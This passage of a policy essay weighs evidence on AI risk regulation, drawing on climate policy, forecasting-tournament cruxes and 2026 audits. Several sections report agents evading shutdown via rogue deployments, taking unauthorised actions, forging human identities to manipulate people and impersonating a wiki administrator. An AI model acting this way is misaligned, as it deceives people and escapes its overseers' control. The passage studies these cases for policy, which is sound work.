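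Almost any emitter could also use this claim to justify inaction. If 50 equal sources produced all the world's emissions, ending any one would barely affect the temperature, but ending all 50 would stop most further warming. The argument would be weaker still for AI, because a rule for five to ten American companies would cover most frontier AI development.

The courts had not decided whether the repeal was lawful as of 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* by the journalist Steven Jones (2026). A group of 24 states, with several cities and counties, challenged it in March. Watts Up With That?, a blog that supports the repeal, complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that by August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments. If judges accept the agency's reading of the law, future presidents will need new legislation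 from Congress before they can regulate greenhouse gases under the same Act.

In September the agency also repealed the 2024 carbon limits for power stations and proposed removing the remaining ones (Steven Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). States and health groups are challenging that repeal too. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* notes that American emissions should keep falling, though more slowly.

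The administration has argued that states should not fill the gap. On 5 October the Supreme Court heard a case in which Boulder, Colorado, wants oil companies to pay for climate damage. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) describes how the Justice Department told the court that the EPA, not the states, is the main regulator of greenhouse gases, even as the EPA was saying that it had no authority to regulate them. The failed 2025 ban on state AI laws would similarly have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

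### Where the comparison fails for AI

AI is an easier problem than climate change in some ways. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that countries have to spend trillions of dollars rebuilding their energy systems, while AI safety measures would cost very little by comparison. Many AI developers also admit that their products could be dangerous, which fossil fuel companies were slow to do. The other differences between the two problems make climate history a less reassuring guide.

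Climate scientists had a physical model they could test. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007. Once they allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions, 14 matched the warming that followed. A tonne of carbon dioxide also has much the same effect wherever it comes from, so a government can tax it. For AI, nobody has an equation that turns training compute into a probability of losing control, or a unit for measuring misalignment. An AI lukewarmer, who expects only mild danger, therefore has no quantity like climate sensitivity against which to test that view.

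The timescale for AI is also much shorter than for climate change. Scientists took 42 years to narrow the official range for climate sensitivity, while Ball thinks superintelligence will probably arrive within 20 years. The old dispute over discount rates therefore matters less. If $1 trillion of damage is ten years away, it is worth $870 billion today at Stern's rate and $585 billion at Nordhaus's. Stern's figure is about 1.5 times Nordhaus's, compared with 53 times for damage a century away. The choice of rate remains important only for people who count the loss of all future generations.

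People could also lose control of AI suddenly, whereas warming gets worse by fractions of a degree and governments can respond at each stage. Nordhaus relied on this gradual pace when he told Weitzman that societies would change course before a catastrophe. His answer is much weaker if, soon after people discover the danger, an AI system can prevent them from correcting it. Ball would reply that physical obstacles and slow adoption give people time even then, so his argument depends on that claim as Nordhaus's depended on warming being slow.

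Another difference is that people who buy fossil fuels don't want the carbon dioxide, which is only a by-product. In AI, the abilities that could make a misaligned system dangerous, such as planning, writing software and acting without supervision, are the ones customers pay for. The private rewards for making AI more capable therefore grow along with the hazard, and a rule that limits the hazard directly is likely to limit the benefits too.

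For the same reason, AI has no counterpart to the solar panel yet. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in the early 2020s, according to Second Thoughts, which doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on price. Ball's argument that customers will pay for alignment implies the opposite. Narrow tools could replace general models for some jobs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. For the rest, the substitute would have to be a general model that matches its rivals on capability and price, and whose developer can show that it will stay under control, which no company can yet do.

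## What evidence would change minds on each point?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to work out what evidence would bring them closer together. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. In the institute's earlier tournament, they had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who were much more concerned. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them.

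The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Researchers and participants collected about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030.

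*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported that sceptics and concerned participants barely changed their views. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited governments' growing attention to AI rather than anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Small shifts may be normal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent clearly reported that beliefs had changed.

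### The best cruxes they found

The table gives the median answers to five of the questions. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| What might happen by 2030 | Chance of it: sceptics, concerned | Sceptics' risk if it does, if it doesn't | Concerned group's risk if it does, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1%, 25% | 1%, 0.10% | 25%, 22.8% |
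| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 2%, 23.8% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3%, 20% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 6%, 32.4% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20%, 10% | 0.12%, 0.10% | 20%, 23.8% |
| The US government requires tests before release | 10%, 80% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 21%, 21% |

The first question was the best at bringing the groups together, but it would narrow their disagreement only slightly. In a typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, Blake is a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, while Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators find these abilities by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's hardly moves, so they end up about 30 points apart. If evaluators don't find them, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Between them, the pair gave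 a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, so the expected gap is 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. By the researchers' own measure, which uses a logarithmic score, the reduction is about 5%.

Sceptics would become ten times as worried if evaluators found something, but they thought that very unlikely. Most of the expected agreement would therefore come from evaluators finding nothing.

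The answers to the second and third questions would change only the concerned group's views, since that group trusted alignment researchers. The sceptics' own best question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each side would listen mainly to people like itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to know of one question that would settle it, because if they did, they would already disagree less.

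AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, but according to these answers, that should change almost nobody's view. Faster economic growth would not change the view of the median member of either group.

### What has happened since 2023?

The evaluators in the first question are METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In February and March 2026 it examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to stop. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

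METR came close to answering the 2023 question with a yes, which requires agents that can evade shutdown outside the laboratory. It did so more than four years before the deadline, so the sceptics' 1% forecast for a yes now looks much too low. If a sceptic with the group's median answers now gives a yes an even chance, they should put the risk at 0.55%, which is more than four times the old estimate but still far below 20%.

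Even a 0.12% risk is enough to justify some rules. At that risk, using the higher estimate of the loss, the example rule that removes a tenth of the danger is worth about four times its cost. One sceptic told the researchers, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The gap between the two groups' estimates matters much more for a ban, because one of Charles Jones's cutoffs for a ban, 4.9%, lies between them.

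A newer survey suggests that the speed of AI progress should matter more than participants thought in 2023. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's answer was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress meant AI that could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. By 2030 it should be roughly clear which description fits better.

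The panel also forecast smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of one by 2050, higher than the median expert's 62%. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction may already expect a serious accident, so one such accident should not change their minds much.

Forecasters' records can't show whom to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasters' accuracy on 38 short-term questions from a tournament with their views about long-term dangers and found no significant relationship. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but accuracy over eight years may still be weak evidence of who is right about a danger that no one has seen.

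### Evidence for each layer

The table lists observations that should change a fair-minded person's view of size, tractability or cost. The dates are judgements about when enough evidence could be available.

| Layer | Strengthens the case for intervention | Weakens it | Known by | Already observed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Agents repeatedly hide serious misconduct from their developers during ordinary work | Three more generations of models show none, although outsiders can inspect company records | End of 2028 | Agents deceived outsiders |
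| Size | AI research keeps accelerating as AI does more of it | The pace levels off even as AI does more | End of 2027 | One company's pace roughly doubled |
| Size | Evaluators find that agents can spread and resist shutdown | Evaluators with good access still find that they can't | End of 2030 | Small rogue deployments became plausible |
| Tractability | Auditors find dangerous gaps and companies close them | Companies pass audits, then have incidents the auditors should have foreseen | End of 2029 | Voluntary reviews only |
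| Tractability | Official reports reveal incidents nobody outside knew about | Outsiders keep finding incidents first | End of 2027 | A company apparently kept one incident quiet for months |
| Tractability | Chinese developers accept similar duties | They refuse, and overtake American developers because of the rules | End of 2028 | China's rules mostly address other dangers |
| Cost | The laws delay releases by days | They delay releases by months | End of 2027 | Too early to tell |
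| Cost | Companies keep growing past the $500 million revenue threshold | Companies leave, or stop just below it | End of 2028 | Too early to tell |
| Cost | Each developer spends hundreds of hours a year on compliance | Each spends many thousands | End of 2027 | Forecasts only |

### Do agents hide what they do?

Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes how they created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They opened an account whose name matched the administrator's except for a nearly identical Cyrillic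 letter.

Someone who receives a message from a false administrator is deceived whether or not we call the sender "rogue", a word Moody fairly dislikes because it makes software sound like a person. The better reason for caution is that these agents were apparently trying to complete tasks people had given them, which is less worrying than an agent that pursues its own aim and hides it from its developer for weeks. Evidence of such an agent should shift Dean Ball's view considerably, because he told 80,000 Hours that rogue models did not seem to be where the technology was heading.

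If several generations of models pass with no such case, people should move the other way. But the absence of cases is good evidence only if someone would have noticed the misconduct. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Outside investigators would need records of how companies use their models internally, as well as test results.

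### Is AI research accelerating?

METR has also estimated how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

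At twice the old pace, a year's progress takes six months, which falls between the four and a half and eight months in Ball's two fastest scenarios. The comparison is rough, because METR measured performance on tasks and Ball was writing about efficiency. METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the tests. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4, at which a year's progress takes about eight and a half months.

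One measurement cannot show whether the pace jumped once or keeps rising. Finding about the same speed-up in late 2027, even with AI doing more of the research, would strengthen Ball's argument about diminishing returns, while finding that the pace had doubled again would strengthen Paul Christiano's worry. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepted that the estimates could be wrong or developers could hit a bottleneck.

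### Do outside reviews reveal or prevent anything?

The same assessment was a trial of outside auditing. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

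A sceptic of audits should give this some weight, because independent reviewers examined confidential evidence and publicly questioned a company's judgement. But readers cannot check the reviewers' reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors.

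Voluntary reviewers also depend on companies' goodwill. When METR reviewed four companies in the spring, it let any of them withdraw without telling the public. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend or that mattered little to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although the company redacted nothing. A legal duty to admit auditors would remove the option to withdraw, but it would not by itself make the auditors' findings public.

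None of this shows that reviews prevent harm. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, so the earliest useful evidence should arrive in 2029. The best evidence would be an auditor's report of a weakness, followed by a repair that other experts agree was necessary. Incident counts would be less informative, since a good reporting system can make them rise.

Incident reports should be easier to judge. According to Moody, OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki incident for many months before the public did. If state officials publish summaries of incidents that journalists had missed, the reporting laws are adding information. If outsiders continue to find the important cases first, either the legal definition of an incident is too narrow or companies are ignoring it. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) argued that policymakers needed reliable facts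 about what AI systems had done. People who disagree on the other points could still support collecting these facts.

The 2023 participants also answered questions about tractability. Most of the concerned group expected the government to require tests before release, but their median estimate of the risk was 21% with or without such a rule. They answered in ten minutes or less, and may also have taken a new rule as a sign that AI had become more dangerous. Even so, supporters of mandatory testing cannot assume that everyone who fears AI thinks testing works. On a separate question about AI regulation, which participants considered for longer, the concerned group's median was 18% with regulation and 28% without it.

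### What will show the cost of the new laws?

California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's start in January 2027. A fair test of the burden these laws impose needs evidence about the laws themselves. An export-control order caused the 18 days without Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic chose its six-week training delay itself, so neither is evidence against a transparency law.

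Developers could publish how much time passed between each model's final internal tests and its release, and how much of that time went to legal paperwork. A delay of days would support those who say these laws impose little burden. If delays regularly lasted months, supporters of the laws would have to reconsider, unless developers had spent the time fixing dangerous faults.

Companies that avoid the heavier duties may be harder to spot than companies that leave a state. If several developers reported revenue just under $500 million for years, or split into smaller firms, that would suggest the threshold was holding back competition. Compliance spending is easier to count, but companies have reasons to exaggerate it. Researchers could compare the companies' figures with the Commerce Department's forecast of 333 hours per developer for its similar reporting rule.

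Evidence about pre-approval may come sooner. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the institute's panel both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The June suspension didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Who has said what would change their mind?

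Ball has been clearer than most about what would change his mind. He would support a ban if he thought an AI could master molecular machines overnight. A reasoning model's performance has already changed his view of state regulation. By signing the letter on pacing, he also accepted that faster automated research could call for government action. However, he does not appear to have said which finding would raise his 0.01% estimate, or how far.

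David Sacks said he was open to more evidence of an imminent catastrophe but does not seem to have specified what would count. Juan Londono could accept a federal framework that overrode state rules, which is a condition about the law. Neither he nor Adam Thierer appears to have named an observation about AI itself that would change their minds. Thierer's position may still be consistent, because he objects to a ban mostly for the harm it would do.

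Among supporters of intervention, Max Tegmark's condition for allowing superintelligence is broad agreement among scientists that it is safe. A company could meet his narrower demand with a good quantitative case that a particular model is safe. Olle Häggström wants most of the world's population to consent, which no laboratory result could provide. The concerned participants in the 2023 project gave the most precise answers. An accepted solution to alignment would have cut their median risk estimate to 2%.

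Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want an indefinite pause. Such a proposal especially needs a stated condition for ending it, because without one its supporters could treat every safe year as proof that the pause was working.

The blueprint that Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors proposed in 2024 is a better model, because it would set the conditions for intervention in advance. A legislature could, for example, require independent audits once two separate teams found that AI had doubled the pace of research. Supporters and opponents would both know what evidence was needed and what rule would follow from it.

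### Is either side unfalsifiable?

Some critics say that no evidence could count against the position. Ball's remark that success and failure at alignment might look alike gives this criticism some support. Someone who holds the position and loses the argument about the size of the risk can also switch to arguing that regulation will not work, and then that it costs too much.

Switching to another objection like this is legitimate if that objection was there from the start. Ball does well by that test on the California bills, and the Chamber of Progress does badly.

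People can also dismiss evidence of danger by treating each warning as reassurance. One sceptic in the 2023 project, whom the researchers call James, was not worried that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, partly because he expected people to respond with more safety work. He may well be right about that. But anyone who thinks the risk is low because society will react cannot also oppose every reaction, and needs to say which measures they expect and would support.

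Supporters of intervention face the same charge. If a model misbehaves, they can call it misaligned, and if it behaves well, they can say it is hiding its aims. Either explanation could be true of a particular model, but good and bad behavior cannot both raise the estimated risk. If finding misconduct would make someone more worried, a careful search that finds none has to make them at least slightly less worried.

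Yael's answers follow this rule exactly. Her risk estimate was 30.5% if evaluators found dangerous abilities and 19.4% if they did not. She put the chance of such a finding at 31.5%, so the weighted average is her original estimate of 22.9%. The concerned group was less settled on what it would mean if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The group's median risk estimate if this happened was 37% in a ten-minute version of the question, but 17% in a version people spent about an hour on. The 17% was lower than the group's estimate if it did not happen, perhaps because some expected such disasters to provoke an effective response. Unless people decide in advance how they would interpret a disaster, both sides will be able to cite it afterwards as support for their view.

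Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor test of either view. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk of an AI takeover is equally likely to be 10% or practically zero. The table shows how confident they should be in the 10% figure after years without a takeover, and repeats the calculation with 1% in place of 10%.

| Years without a takeover | Belief in a 10% yearly risk | Belief in a 1% yearly risk |
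|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 37% | 49% |
| 10 | 26% | 47% |

Ten safe years should seriously weaken the first worry but hardly affect the second. They also wouldn't test tractability, since regulation might be the reason they were safe. Earlier signs, such as those in the table of evidence, are more useful.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* offers a more honest way to state these views. If a die has a star on one side, blanks on two, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. CSET calls the lower figure belief and the higher one plausibility, and argues that most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance like that about the unseen sides. A sceptic who reports what the evidence has shown and a worried person who reports what it has not ruled out could therefore both be right. They would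 agree more as more evidence came in, so each should say what evidence they want to see next.

### What would evidence leave unsettled?

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, found that the disputes were mainly about causes and predictions rather than morality, so evidence could help resolve them. But the guests were mostly arguing about how dangerous AI is. What governments should do about it depends more on values.

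One such value is the weight people give to future generations. At Ball's estimate of the risk, the example rule's benefit is smaller than its cost if only people alive today count. Someone who agrees with him on every fact but gives future generations twice the combined weight of everyone alive would put the benefit three times as high, just above the cost, and would adopt the rule. Research can help estimate how many people might live in the future, but it can't determine how much weight a voter should give them.

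People also differ in how much they would give up to avoid the worst outcome. One of the sceptics thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Someone who multiplies probabilities by losses would spend up to 25 times as much to remove the 25% risk. Caution can also be a reason to oppose regulation. A person who fears tyranny most might accept a risk of losing control of AI rather than a slightly smaller risk of permanent state control.

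Trust in governments and companies depends partly on evidence, so the observations about audits, withheld incidents and unexplained restrictions should all affect it. People would still disagree about who has the right to decide. Some would rather have an elected government make a mistake with everyone's safety than have a company make the right choice without asking them. Others think officials should need a very strong reason to stop anyone from building or publishing software, even if those officials would usually use that power well.
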